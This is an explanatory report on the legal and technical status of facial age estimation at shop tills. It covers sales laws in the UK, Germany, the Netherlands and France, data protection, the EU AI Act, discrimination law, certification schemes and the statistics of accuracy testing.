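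States set the rules for alcohol sales. California bans alcohol sales at self-checkouts, so a retailer there cannot use a camera to approve them, though a cashier at a staffed till could still use one as a prompt to ask for ID. In states that allow alcohol sales at self-checkouts, a retailer would have to check whether the law or its licence requires ID from everyone, from customers who look young, or from no specified group. An estimate has an obvious role only in the second case.

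### Germany, the Netherlands and France

Germany's Youth Protection Act leaves shops more room to rely on a face estimate than English alcohol law does. Traders must check a customer's age in cases of doubt, and the customer has to prove it in a suitable manner. The Act does not require a hologram or any particular document. A supermarket can argue that an estimate well above the limit leaves no doubt, so it has met its duty. It can also point to the Act's rule on vending machines, which may sell alcohol in business premises if technical devices or constant supervision ensure that minors cannot take it. The German parliament has therefore at least accepted that a machine can enforce an age limit.

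However, "ensure" is a demanding standard for software that, at best, lets through about 2 per cent of 17-year-olds. EDEKA, a large retailer, accepts the risk at its tills in Stuttgart and Düsseldorf, which is some evidence of what the law allows but not a legal ruling. German tills also need two limits, because the legal age is 16 for beer and wine and 18 for spirits. A challenge age of 25 leaves a nine-year margin for beer, so under-age customers should get through much less often than with spirits.

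Under Dutch law, by contrast, a shop may not supply alcohol to a person unless it has established from an identity document that the person is at least 18. The only exception is for someone who has unmistakably reached that age. A shop that sells without checking can therefore be in breach even if the customer turns out to be 19. An estimate of 60 might help to show that a customer was unmistakably an adult, but a glance from the attendant would do just as well. For a customer estimated at 26, the retailer would have to convince the authorities that software with an average error of two or three years can show that the customer is unmistakably 18 or over.

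France is stricter still. Its Public Health Code requires anyone supplying alcohol or tobacco to make the customer prove that they are an adult, with no exception for customers who look old enough. Cashiers might not ask every pensioner for a card, but a retailer could hardly cite that as permission to replace the proof with an estimate. The French data protection regulator has separately objected to age-estimating cameras in tobacconists' shops because it considers them neither necessary nor proportionate.

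## What do privacy, equality and AI laws require of the shop and the vendor?

Even where sales laws let a shop rely on a face estimate, it must still comply with data protection law, because it photographs its customers, and with equality law, because the software works worse for some groups than for others. The European Union also has rules for artificial intelligence. Data protection has caused the most trouble so far. The French regulator rejected age-estimating cameras in tobacconists' shops in 2025, while the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has encouraged websites to use the same kind of software under nearly the same law.

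### When a face image becomes biometric data

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), Britain's post-Brexit version of the EU's GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes a picture of a customer's face, even if the till deletes it within a second. The shop may also be able to link the picture to a name through a card payment or loyalty account.

Biometric data is a narrower category. Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the ICO's draft guidance on biometric data* quotes a definition of it as data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms "the unique identification" of that person. An ordinary photograph meets this definition only once software turns the face into measurements that could identify the person.

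The strictest rules apply to special category data, which includes information about health, religion and ethnic origin. Biometric data falls into this category only if an organisation uses it to uniquely identify someone. The organisation then needs a legal justification in addition to the ordinary one.

| What the shop's system does | Personal data? | Biometric data? | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|---|
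| Films customers with a security camera | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Estimates age, then deletes the image | Yes | Disputed | No, in the ICO's view |
| Matches a selfie to a passport photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises a customer who failed an earlier scan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dispute about age estimation is over whether the features a neural network computes to estimate age are biometric data. *Position* (2026), a machine-learning paper, acknowledges that they might be if they carry enough information to tell people apart, but argues that age estimators do not process such data. The answer could well vary between products. The argument would be harder to make for SwinAge, the Indian estimator, because its features come from a face-recognition network.

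The dispute matters little for most shops, because the special category rules depend on whether the features are used to identify people, and a till that only estimates ages does not do that. But a shop can easily bring itself under those rules. If a 17-year-old fails the scan at one till and walks to the next, the software can refuse him a second attempt only by using facial recognition. Limiting each purchase to one scan avoids this but does less to stop him.

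### The Information Commissioner's view

In October 2021 the ICO published an opinion on age checks for online services, saying that age estimation "may" involve biometric data. Yoti cautiously welcomed the opinion but complained that it did not explain when analysing a face falls outside the special category rules. Yoti was then in the ICO's "sandbox", a programme in which ICO staff advise businesses on new products, and the ICO's *Yoti sandbox exit report* (2022) records that the question became an extra task. The ICO concluded in 2022 that facial age estimation does not use special category data, because its purpose is not to identify individuals uniquely.

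The opposite conclusion would have made age estimation harder to justify, but would not have ruled it out. Biometric Update's *Age verification laws in the UK and US reassessed* quotes the ICO's opinion that a service can probably rely on "substantial public interest" if its use of biometric data to check ages is proportionate. The trade association AVPA says the law does not always require consent, even for sensitive data.

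The ICO has since become more positive about facial age estimation. In a 2026 open letter, it told online platforms that it expected them to enforce their minimum ages with "current viable technologies", and gave estimation as an example, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO wants platforms to go further on age assurance*. But Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, called estimation a disproportionate interference with privacy in *ORG response to ICO the use of age assurance* (2022), and wanted to keep self-declaration, in which users state their own age.

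Both the letter and the criticism concern online services, where the alternative is often a form in which a child can enter a false date of birth. In a shop, the alternative is an attendant, who can look at a customer without collecting any data. Facial age estimation is therefore harder to justify in a shop than on a website, and a shop should not treat the ICO's letter as approval to use it at the till.

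### What a shop has to show

The shop decides why and how to scan customers, which makes it the "controller", the party with the main responsibility under data protection law. The vendor is usually a "processor" that acts on the shop's instructions. But if the vendor keeps the images to train its next estimator, it is using them for its own purpose and needs its own justification. The ICO's *Age assurance* guidance tells organisations not to reuse information from an age check for any incompatible purpose.

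The shop needs a **legal basis** for the scan. The ICO's *Expectations for age assurance and data protection compliance*, written for online services, names legal obligation and legitimate interests as the most likely bases. Legal obligation is a poor fit for a shop, because a law that requires age checks does not require a camera. For alcohol in England and Wales, the government says that shops may not use a camera to check age. If the government is right, the scan could also breach data protection law, which requires organisations to use personal data lawfully.

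To rely on legitimate interests, the shop must identify an interest, show that the scan is necessary for it, and weigh it against the customers' rights. The ICO says children's interests need particular weight. The shop cannot avoid scanning children, because the system is meant to detect underage customers.

Consent is a third option, and it suits a screen that lets customers choose between a scan and a check by staff. A sign at the entrance would not be enough. A CNIL official told Baqué (2025), in *Nacera Bekhat, CNIL*, that customers do not agree to anything by walking down an aisle. Customers must also be free to refuse. If the scan takes two seconds and the attendant takes ten minutes, few people in a hurry have a real alternative. In the 2022 supermarket trials, 54 per cent of eligible customers did not use the technology, which suggests that refusing was easy enough.

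Whether the scan is necessary depends on what the shop says it is for. If the purpose is to prevent under-age sales, the shop needs evidence that cameras do this, which the 2022 trials did not provide. There is better evidence that cameras save staff time, but saving time is a weaker reason to scan a child's face. The shop would also have to explain why it could not use digital proof of age instead. It could reasonably answer that few customers used such apps in the trials, and that the apps carry their own privacy risks because they hold identity documents.

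**Proportionality** depends heavily on the design. In the earlier example of 10,000 attempts to buy alcohol, the shop would scan 9,900 adults as well as 100 seventeen-year-olds. The intrusion on each adult is small if the camera stays off until the customer touches the screen and the system deletes the image within seconds, but much larger if the camera scans the queue all day. The software should also ignore bystanders, because the next person in line has not agreed to a scan.

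Before the camera takes a picture, the screen should give **notice** of what the software does, who receives the image, when they delete it, and how to buy the product without a scan. The wording has to make sense to a 16-year-old.

The shop must also write a data protection **impact assessment** before it starts scanning if the scanning is likely to put people's rights at high risk. New technology that analyses children's faces in a public place almost certainly meets that condition. The assessment describes the system, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and explains how the shop will reduce each risk. A shop could easily miss the risk that somebody later turns on image storage through a software update.

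**Deletion** is simple for the image but harder for the log, which the shop would need after an illegal sale. The log is probably personal data too, because security footage or a card payment could link an entry to a person. The shop should keep the log only as long as it might need it for a complaint or a prosecution.

The law has extra safeguards for decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. They probably do not apply here, because a delay in buying wine is minor and an attendant deals with everyone the software refuses. For serious breaches of data protection law, the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

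### Why France rejected the tobacconists' cameras

Some French tobacconists installed cameras that estimated the ages of the people in front of them and showed the seller a green or red light, with the threshold set at 18 or 21. The makers presented the cameras as private because they analysed each image on the device, without storing or sending it. *CNIL rozpoczyna proces konsultacji ws. kamer „rozszerzonych” do sprawdzania wieku* (2025), from the Polish data protection authority UODO, notes that its French counterpart, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), consulted the parties involved. On 11 July 2025 the CNIL announced that the cameras were neither necessary nor proportionate.

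CNIL repeated this conclusion in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), which describes the devices as a way to avoid selling tobacco, alcohol and gambling products to minors. The announcement is the regulator's interpretation of the law, not a court judgment or a fine, but a shop that ignores it risks both.

PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops* gives the most detailed account of CNIL's reasoning. CNIL first argued that tobacconists must ask for proof of age whatever colour the light is, because the devices "can only estimate the age of people, without certainty" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard*, 2025). Since the scan would then not replace any step that the law requires, CNIL concluded that it was unnecessary. CNIL also feared that a green light would discourage sellers from asking. The charity Addictions France welcomed the decision in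 *Caméras « augmentées » pour estimer l’âge* (2025), arguing that no technology should replace retailers' own checks.

This premise is correct under French law, but it compares the camera with a tobacconist who obeys that law, and many do not. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, noted in *Ban on the sale of tobacco and vaping products to minors* that the ban was very poorly enforced. *“Augmented” cameras in tobacco shops* (2025), by the anti-smoking campaigners Génération sans tabac, cites test purchases in which two-thirds of tobacconists sold to minors. A red light might prompt some of these sellers to ask for proof of age, though others might ignore it.

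CNIL's second premise, that customers cannot easily object, is the strongest argument against the cameras as installed and the easiest problem to fix. The GDPR gives people a right to object to many uses of their data, but these cameras ran by default and analysed everyone in range, including people who were plainly adults. By the time a customer noticed the camera, it had already scanned her. Only legislation can remove the right to object, and tobacconists had no such law to rely on. CNIL's *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020* (2020), an opinion on an earlier camera scheme, explains that such legislation must be necessary and proportionate.

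The third premise, which CNIL put forward, is that if ordinary shops analyse faces, people will get used to algorithmic surveillance in public places, even if each device works locally and stores nothing. This is a prediction about the combined effect of many cameras, so one shop can't refute it, though one shop wouldn't cause that effect alone.

Génération sans tabac also says that CNIL warned about bias and considered the scans to involve sensitive biometric data. CNIL's annual report mentions neither point. CNIL's conclusion does not depend on either, because the GDPR requires any use of personal data to be necessary, whether or not the data is sensitive.

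**The industry's reply** came partly from the trade press, where Biometric Update's *Age estimation at the shop, age verification online* responded to the campaigners' account rather than to CNIL's own text. It called it contradictory to object to real-time analysis by a device that stores nothing, but the objection is consistent because software can analyse an image without keeping it. It also called the worry about normalisation "laughable" in a world full of phone cameras and social networks. A camera that keeps no images does reveal less about a person than a Facebook account does, but people choose to open the account, and the number of cameras already in use is not a reason to add another.

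The article's better argument is that France requires arguably more intrusive age checks on pornography sites, but this comparison has two weaknesses. The Conseil d'État refused to suspend the online rule because the case was not urgent, and expressly did not decide whether the rule was lawful. Unlike a shop, a website also has no cashier who could ask for a passport. More accurate software would not refute CNIL's first premise, because even a very good estimate is not proof of age.

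The closest later ruling is the Conseil d'État's *Nice* decision of 30 January 2026, which held that the city could not use algorithms to analyse footage from school entrances because the law that permits video surveillance in public spaces does not authorise it. The decision does not cover shops, but it suggests that French judges will want explicit legal authority for such systems. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, discusses a bill that would allow "augmented" cameras in shops and shopping centres on a trial basis. Even if the bill passes, tobacconists will still have to ask for proof of age.

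### Would the argument stop an optional camera at a self-checkout?

A self-checkout camera can stay off until the customer chooses the scan, so most of the second premise no longer applies. A customer who asks for a member of staff instead has in effect objected, and the camera never scans her. Bystanders are still a problem, since other shoppers appeared in the background during the English trials. Génération sans tabac itself contrasted the French cameras with Dutch ones that ask for consent first.

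Normalisation is still a concern when customers switch the camera on themselves, though a weaker one. If half of customers get used to a face scan when they buy wine, a supermarket may find it easier to introduce face scans for other purposes.

The first premise of CNIL's argument depends on the sales law rather than the camera. A French supermarket has to ask every buyer of alcohol for proof of age, so a scan would not lawfully save it any work. The argument would probably rule out an optional camera there too. The argument is weaker where sellers need not ask everyone for proof, as with alcohol in Germany or vapes in England.

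According to its annual report, CNIL reminded retailers in May 2025 of the rules for "augmented" cameras that some chains had installed at self-checkouts. This implies that a shop can comply with the rules and that CNIL does not object to every camera there.

When the Spanish regulator, AEPD, was asked whether online services could rely on facial age estimation alone to safeguard children, it replied that "the most likely answer would be no", according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation gets OK from Spanish regulator as part of cumulative approach*. It thought estimation would probably be acceptable as one step among several. A till that sends doubtful cases to an attendant fits that description fairly well, except when it approves adults without any further check.

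### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the purpose their makers intend. It applies to companies outside the EU that sell there, so it covers Yoti's software in German checkouts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR because it omits the GDPR's condition about unique identification. A vendor's claim that its estimator uses no biometric data could therefore be correct under the GDPR but wrong under the AI Act.

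The Act calls a system **biometric categorisation** if it assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. A till that sorts customers into "25 or over" and "under 25" does this. The Act makes an exception for a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and "strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". A supermarket might argue that the age check is ancillary to selling groceries, but it could hardly call the camera technically necessary when an attendant can check ages.

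Biometric categorisation is high-risk only if the system infers a sensitive characteristic, meaning one on the GDPR's special category list, which does not include age. The draft guidelines therefore place age estimation outside the high-risk rules, and one of their examples is a camera that stops minors from using a tobacco vending machine. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft the same way.

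Having an attendant present does not change this classification, because the Commission bases it on the system's purpose, not on whether a human is involved. However, the draft guidelines treat linked components as one system, so a till that also compared customers' faces with a database of suspected shoplifters could become high-risk.

A vendor could have the same problem if it tried to correct its estimator's errors for some ethnic groups. Software that inferred a customer's ethnic origin from the face before adjusting the age estimate would be inferring a sensitive characteristic, and inferring race could fall under an outright ban.

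The makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, and design for accuracy and human oversight. These duties don't apply to makers of age estimators, but since 2 August 2026 Article 50 of the Act has required a shop using one to tell customers that a biometric categorisation system is operating. A clear message on the screen before the scan should satisfy this requirement.

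The classification could still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). If it reversed its view of age estimation, vendors would have time to adapt, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026.

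A system that falls outside the high-risk rules can still be unlawful. The vending machine in the Commission's example would still have to comply with the GDPR, and CNIL's argument would apply to it in France.

The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help vendors in the EU, who need to know people's ethnic origin to check whether their software makes more mistakes with some groups.

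### Indirect discrimination

Such mistakes can break British equality law even if nobody intended them. The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, prohibits indirect discrimination by shops. A customer has a claim if the shop applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule puts people who share her race, sex or another protected characteristic, including her, at a particular disadvantage. The shop has a defence if it can show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

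Suppose a supermarket estimates customers' ages from their faces when they buy vapes. For most customers, its estimator has an average error of 2.6 years and no overall bias, but it underestimates the ages of customers of East Asian descent by two years on average. The bell-curve model gives the share of customers aged 30 and a half whom the till sends for an ID check.

| Challenge age T | Customers of East Asian descent | Other customers |
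|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14% | 4.6% |
| 28 | 44% | 22% |

A 30-year-old woman of Chinese descent has left her driving licence at home. The software estimates that she is 24, and the attendant refuses the sale because anyone it places below 25 must prove their age. The rule applies to everyone, but with the threshold at 25, people like her are asked for proof three times as often as the others. If one in ten customers carries no ID, the shop turns away about 14 in every 1,000 customers of her group and age, and 5 in every 1,000 of the others.

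A customer who claims discrimination does not have to explain why the software underestimates her age. The Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that a claimant must show the disadvantage but not the reason for it. The disadvantage is hard to prove because the shop probably does not record its customers' ethnic origin, so she might have to rely on published tests of the same software.

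Keeping vapes from children is plainly a legitimate aim, but it would be harder for the shop to show that it could not have achieved this with less disadvantage to her group. The gaps between groups vary greatly from one algorithm to another, so if a rival product let through as few minors with a smaller gap, the shop would have to explain why it did not buy that product. The shop could probably justify a modest gap if it had compared products and tested its own tills, but would be in a much weaker position if it had done neither.

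Changing the challenge age does not solve the problem. Setting a lower one for East Asian customers would be direct race discrimination, which a shop cannot defend as proportionate. Raising the challenge age to 28 for everyone reduces the ratio between the groups from 3:1 to 2:1, but widens the gap from about 9 percentage points to 22. The shop could use the ratio to argue that the rule had become fairer, and the customer could use the gap to argue that it had become less fair.

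**Disabled customers** may have a simpler claim, because shops must make reasonable adjustments for them and must plan these before anyone complains. Cameras in the 2022 trials could not capture people in wheelchairs, and the retailers' own evaluation recommended a fix. A shop that installed such cameras now would struggle to defend them.

Police forces, as public bodies, must also consider how their decisions affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Cumbria and Lancashire police give age estimation devices to shops instead of using them on the public themselves, but they would still be wise to check the error rates by race and sex before doing so.

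### Biometric privacy law in Illinois

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, and the state law companies fear most is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The Act covers any "scan of hand or face geometry". Before a business collects one, it must tell the customer in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data.

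Customers can sue without proving any loss. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. Even so, a supermarket that negligently scanned 10,000 customers without a release could owe $10 million.

Whether the Act covers age estimation depends, much as in Britain, on whether the data can identify a person. In *Zellmer v Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the Act does not cover data that cannot identify anyone, and rejected a claim over numerical "face signatures" on that ground. A vendor could make the same argument for an estimator that discards its features at once, but the decision does not bind the courts in Illinois. Since the 2024 amendment also allows electronic signatures, a supermarket there could ask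 for the release on the till's screen before the camera turns on.

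## What must a vendor prove before deployment, and what does a certificate show?

No law in England and Wales sets a minimum accuracy for age estimators, so a vendor has to prove only what its customers ask for. It usually offers them a certificate, a list of standards and its place in NIST's results, and a shop can easily mistake any of these for official approval.

| | Example | What it means for a shop |
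|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Digital proof of age for alcohol must come from a registered service | The shop has to comply |
| Voluntary standard | ISO/IEC 27566-1 | Good practice, binding only if a law, licence or contract adopts it |
| Certificate | A certification body's statement about one version of an estimator | That version met the named rules when the certifier checked it |
| NIST ranking | The share of 17-year-olds an algorithm passed at a challenge age of 25 | A measurement on NIST's photographs, with no pass mark |

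The trade press sometimes reports test results as though vendors had passed an exam, as Biometric Update did with NIST's first results in its headline *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* (2024). But Hanaoka and colleagues state that naming a product in their NIST report does not imply that NIST recommends or endorses it.

A certificate does not change the government's position that shops in England and Wales may not use age estimation for alcohol sales. For vape sales, a certificate could help a shop argue that it took all reasonable steps.

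### The standards

| Standard | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025 | Age assurance of every kind | Current |
| PAS 1296:2018 | Age check services in the UK | Withdrawn |
| IEEE 2089.1:2024 | Online age verification | Current |
| ISO/IEC 30107 | Detecting presentation attacks | Current, in several parts |

**ISO/IEC 27566-1** began as a British proposal and was published in December 2025, according to the Age Verification Providers Association's *ISO/IEC 27566-1*. It covers physical as well as digital settings, as BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) explains, so it applies to tills. It is free to read, which is unusual for an ISO standard, according to Biometric Update's *International age assurance standard to be open, free of charge*.

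The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025) lists the standard's main requirements. A vendor must publish a "practice statement" describing its methods and claimed performance. The vendor must also measure accuracy for each relevant configuration, address differences in error rates between demographic groups, collect as little data as possible and protect the system against attacks. If the system breaks down, it must refuse the customer by default. The shop has duties too, such as keeping access logs that contain no face images.

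The standard does not appear to set a minimum accuracy. A working draft, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), left thresholds to policy makers and gave the sale of liquor as an example. Biometric Update's *Veratad among first certified to ISO 27566 age assurance standard* (2026) describes the final version as a framework and "not a technical specification". In principle, a vendor with a poor error rate could conform by measuring and publishing it honestly. Further parts on methods and measuring performance are still in development.

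PAS 1296 called for providers to define their service's purpose, document their controls and follow general privacy and security principles. It has no current status, so a brochure that still advertises it is out of date.

**IEEE 2089.1** was written for websites but also covers services that estimate age. It requires a provider to answer yes or no unless the customer's date of birth is strictly necessary, to delete personal data it no longer needs, and to let users challenge a result. Its rules for passing a completed check from one provider to another matter little at a till. The Age Check Certification Scheme and the standards body IEEE announced a joint certification programme in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS)*.

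**ISO/IEC 30107** deals with photographs, masks and other attempts to fool a camera. Under its third part, which covers testing and reporting, testers report how often each type of attack succeeds and how often the detector wrongly rejects a genuine person. That part sets no maximum for either rate, so "tested to ISO/IEC 30107" means little without the results, which apply only to the attacks tested.

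### Who certifies an estimator?

The Age Check Certification Scheme is a not-for-profit company that writes the rules and keeps a public registry. Another company, AVID Certification Services, does the auditing and certifying, according to the scheme's *About the Scheme*. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredits AVID by checking that it is fit to issue certificates, but does not test the estimators.

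POST, Parliament's science office, confused these roles when it wrote that "the ICO's" scheme can "accredit" age estimation products. The scheme does not belong to the ICO, which approved only the scheme's data protection criteria, in July 2021. According to the ICO's *Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS)* page, this approval is still valid but under review because data protection law has changed.

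UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025), issued that February, covers age estimation certificates under the scheme's 2020 rules. New rules have since replaced those, so a buyer should check whether the latest schedule covers the vendor's certificate.

To get a certificate, a vendor submits its practice statement. An auditor checks the documents and approves a test plan, analysts run the tests, and the auditor compares the results with the raw data and watches the system work. Someone who took no part in the audit or the tests then decides whether to issue the certificate. Excluding the testing, the audit takes at least seven auditor days for one component in one setting, plus one if the vendor claims either of the top two accuracy levels.

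The vendor pays for certification, although the initial application review is free. The certifier quotes a price after that review. Under the Age Check Certification Scheme's *General Scheme Rules* (2026), a vendor that does not pay its invoices can lose its certificate.

### What the scheme tests for Challenge 25

The early certificates covered a narrow task. In 2020 the scheme certified that Yoti's software could tell that an 18-year-old was under 25 with up to 98.86 per cent reliability, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti's AI-powered age estimation software earns independent certification*. Innovative Technology's device received a similar certificate in 2021, with a figure of at least 98.85 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Innovative Technology certified for biometric age verification solutions*.

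Yoti's certificate depended on "performance throttling at uncertainty level 4.6 years", which presumably meant that the software had to withhold an estimate when its uncertainty exceeded 4.6 years. A shop that turned this limit off could not rely on the certificate's 98.86 per cent figure. That figure implies that about 1 in 90 eighteen-year-olds would pass, whereas about 1 in 11 passed when NIST tested a much later Yoti algorithm. Both results may be right, because NIST used different photographs and counted the uncertain cases.

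The scheme now certifies products at one of four levels, based on "classification accuracy", the share of answers that are correct. Its two current rulebooks define the levels differently:

| Level | Accuracy, 2025 technical rules | Accuracy, 2026 general rules | Standard minimum test, 2025 technical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 80% | 30 people |
| Effective | 90% | 95% | 300 people in one demographic group |
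| Highly Effective | 95% | 99% | 300 people in each of at least three skin tones and both sexes |
| Strict | 99% | 99.9% | 3,000 people in several groups and environments |

If a test consisted only of 17-year-olds and the challenge age were 25, Idemia's algorithm idemia-002, which passed 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds in NIST's tests, would be rated Highly Effective under the technical rules but only Effective under the general rules. The median algorithm would drop from Effective to Basic. Because the label depends on which rules are applied, a buyer should ask for the percentage behind it.

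The percentage can also mislead, because it depends on who took part. Suppose a test includes 950 people over 40 and fifty 17-year-olds. A program that always answered "25 or over" would be right 95 per cent of the time and would pass every minor. An auditor should notice the problem, because the rules also require the vendor to report false positives and false negatives, but a customer who sees only "95 per cent accurate" in a brochure would not.

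According to the general rules, the certifier can also test conditions that matter in a shop, such as printed and three-dimensional fakes, different distances and camera angles, and "supermarket-style overhead LED lighting". It can test a complete till if the vendor brings one to its studio. These tests are optional, and visits to working shops typically come only after certification, so a shop should ask which tests the certifier carried out.

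### A certificate for a shop device

Innovative Technology makes MyCheckr, the device that police in Cumbria and Lancashire give to shops. The registry page, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Innovative Technology Ltd*, lists two certificates:

| | Age assurance certificate | Data protection certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ICU Facial Age Estimation Engine (Age Only Mode), with an identifier | ICU Lite, MyCheckr and MyCheckr Mini |
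| Rules | The scheme's 2025 technical rules and ISO/IEC 27566-1 | The scheme's general and data protection rules |
| Valid until | 5 August 2029 | 16 April 2028 |

The age assurance certificate lists the software engine but not the devices that contain it. Those devices appear on the data protection certificate, which has nothing to do with how well they estimate age. A shopkeeper told only that MyCheckr is "certified" could easily miss the difference.

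The registry page does not show the accuracy level, the number of people tested or the challenge age. The scheme's technical rules call for the registry to include the accuracy level and the intended setting. Under those rules, a certificate is valid only when read with its schedule, which lists the limitations, so a shop should ask the vendor for the schedule.

The rulebooks also differ on how long a certificate can last, with a maximum of three years in the technical rules and two in the general rules. A certificate that is valid in December 2026 and runs until August 2029 fits the first limit but not the second.

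### Certifying digital proof of age

The government's trust framework for digital verification services does not cover facial age estimation. Its certifiers use official guidance called GPG 45 to assess how confident a service can be that an identity is real and belongs to the person claiming it. Facial age estimation involves no claim of identity, so certifiers would have nothing to assess, however accurate the software was.

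A digital proof of age for alcohol needs an identity verified to at least "medium" confidence. OfDIA's *What are the certification requirements for digital verification services* (2026) explains that up to three kinds of service may be involved. One verifies the customer's identity, another may use it to establish that they are over 18, and a third holds the proof, typically in a phone app. One company can provide all three. Only the service that verifies identities can be assessed against GPG 45, so a shop whose supplier runs just the app needs to ask who verified the customers.

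OfDIA gives two examples of how a supplier could show that the proof belongs to the person presenting it. The service could compare the customer's face with a picture taken when they set up the proof, or the customer could enter a PIN that sends a photograph to the till for staff to check.

Registration does not show that a service meets the alcohol licensing conditions, and OfDIA expects shops to check this themselves. The register shows which level of confidence a provider can offer. Certificates do not mention alcohol by default, and OfDIA has no plans for a special code for alcohol sales.

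OfDIA is starting to explore a code for age verification in general. It would have to consult before introducing one, and ministers would have to change the regulations to make it compulsory. The code might not cover estimation.

An official framework for estimation at tills would need rules that the trust framework lacks. The most important is a maximum false positive rate for 17-year-olds at a stated challenge age, because the existing standards leave that choice to governments. It would also have to set how many 17-year-olds a vendor must test, from which groups and with what kind of camera. It would need a limit on how many adults the software may stop, or a vendor could pass by stopping everyone. It would also have to specify which updates require a new test and who may change the settings.

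### How many minors does a test need?

Suppose a vendor tests n minors and the software passes none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The limit rises quickly if the software passes even a few:

| Minors tested | Upper limit if none pass | If one passes | If three pass |
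|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 24% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

A test of 300 minors with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A claim of below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 minors, again with no failures. A vendor needs these numbers for each group it makes the claim about. To claim a rate below 1 per cent separately for girls and boys in three skin-tone groups, it must test 1,800 minors, 300 in each of the six groups, with no failures.

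The scheme's technical rules allow smaller tests if the vendor uses suitable statistical methods. For a Highly Effective rating, such a test needs at least 400 people in total and 50 in each key group. But even if the test finds no errors among 50 people, the upper limit on that group's error rate is 5.8 per cent, which is too high to show 95 per cent accuracy. The Strict rating requires an error rate of 1 per cent or less, but with the minimum of 100 people per group, a test with no errors leaves an upper limit of 3 per cent. The overall result may still meet the standard, but the vendor cannot claim on this evidence alone that every group does.

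**Repeated scans** count for much less than new people, because part of the error belongs to the face. If a vendor scans each person m times, and the results of two scans of the same person have a correlation of r, the test is worth roughly this many independent scans:

effective number = total scans / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 30 teenagers are each scanned 100 times and the correlation between scans of the same teenager (r) is 0.5, the 3,000 scans provide about as much information as 59 independent scans. If the test found no errors, it would support a claim that the error rate is below 5 per cent, but not that it is below 0.1 per cent.

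**The ages of the minors** matter just as much. In the NIST results that Hanaoka and colleagues published, the algorithm roc-000 passed 2.0 per cent of 14-year-olds, 3.7 per cent of 15-year-olds, 6.3 per cent of 16-year-olds and 10.3 per cent of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. A vendor could get very different results from the same software by choosing whom to test:

| Minors in the test | Share passed |
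|---|---|
| All aged 17 | 10.3% |
| Equal numbers aged 14, 15, 16 and 17 | 5.6% |
| 70% aged 14, and 10% at each of the other ages | 3.4% |

Testing on younger teenagers can hide a system's errors with 17-year-olds. Idemia-002 wrongly passed about 0.1 per cent of 14-year-olds, so a test of 300 of them would have about a 74 per cent chance of producing no errors. With 300 seventeen-year-olds, the chance would be 0.3 per cent. The vendor could use the younger group's result to advertise a rate "below 1 per cent" for minors when the true rate for 17-year-olds was nearly 2 per cent.

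A perfect score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people were tested and how old they were. In March 2025 the vendor Paravision announced such a score in *100% Precision Score on Challenge 25 Standard Earns “Highly Effective Compliance” Classification* (2025). Biometric Update's *Paravision age estimation aces Challenge 25 test in ACCS evaluation* reports that the scheme's test found no subjects wrongly placed over 25. That result would be outstanding if the subjects were several hundred 17-year-olds, but much less impressive if most were 14 or the test was small.

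A government that set a maximum rate would also have to allow for chance in test results. If the limit were 3 per cent and a product's true rate were 1.9 per cent, the vendor would need to test about 1,300 seventeen-year-olds to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that the product met the limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, about 230 would be enough. A strict limit could therefore keep good products out of shops because their vendors could not recruit enough teenagers.

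### What can change after certification

Vendors update their software often, and an update can make it pass more under-age customers even if it lowers the average error. When NIST tested two successive algorithms from Incode, the newer one had a lower average error for young adults on mugshots and border photographs. But it passed 5.3 per cent of 17-year-olds in immigration photographs, compared with 4.7 per cent for the older one, although that difference may be due to chance.

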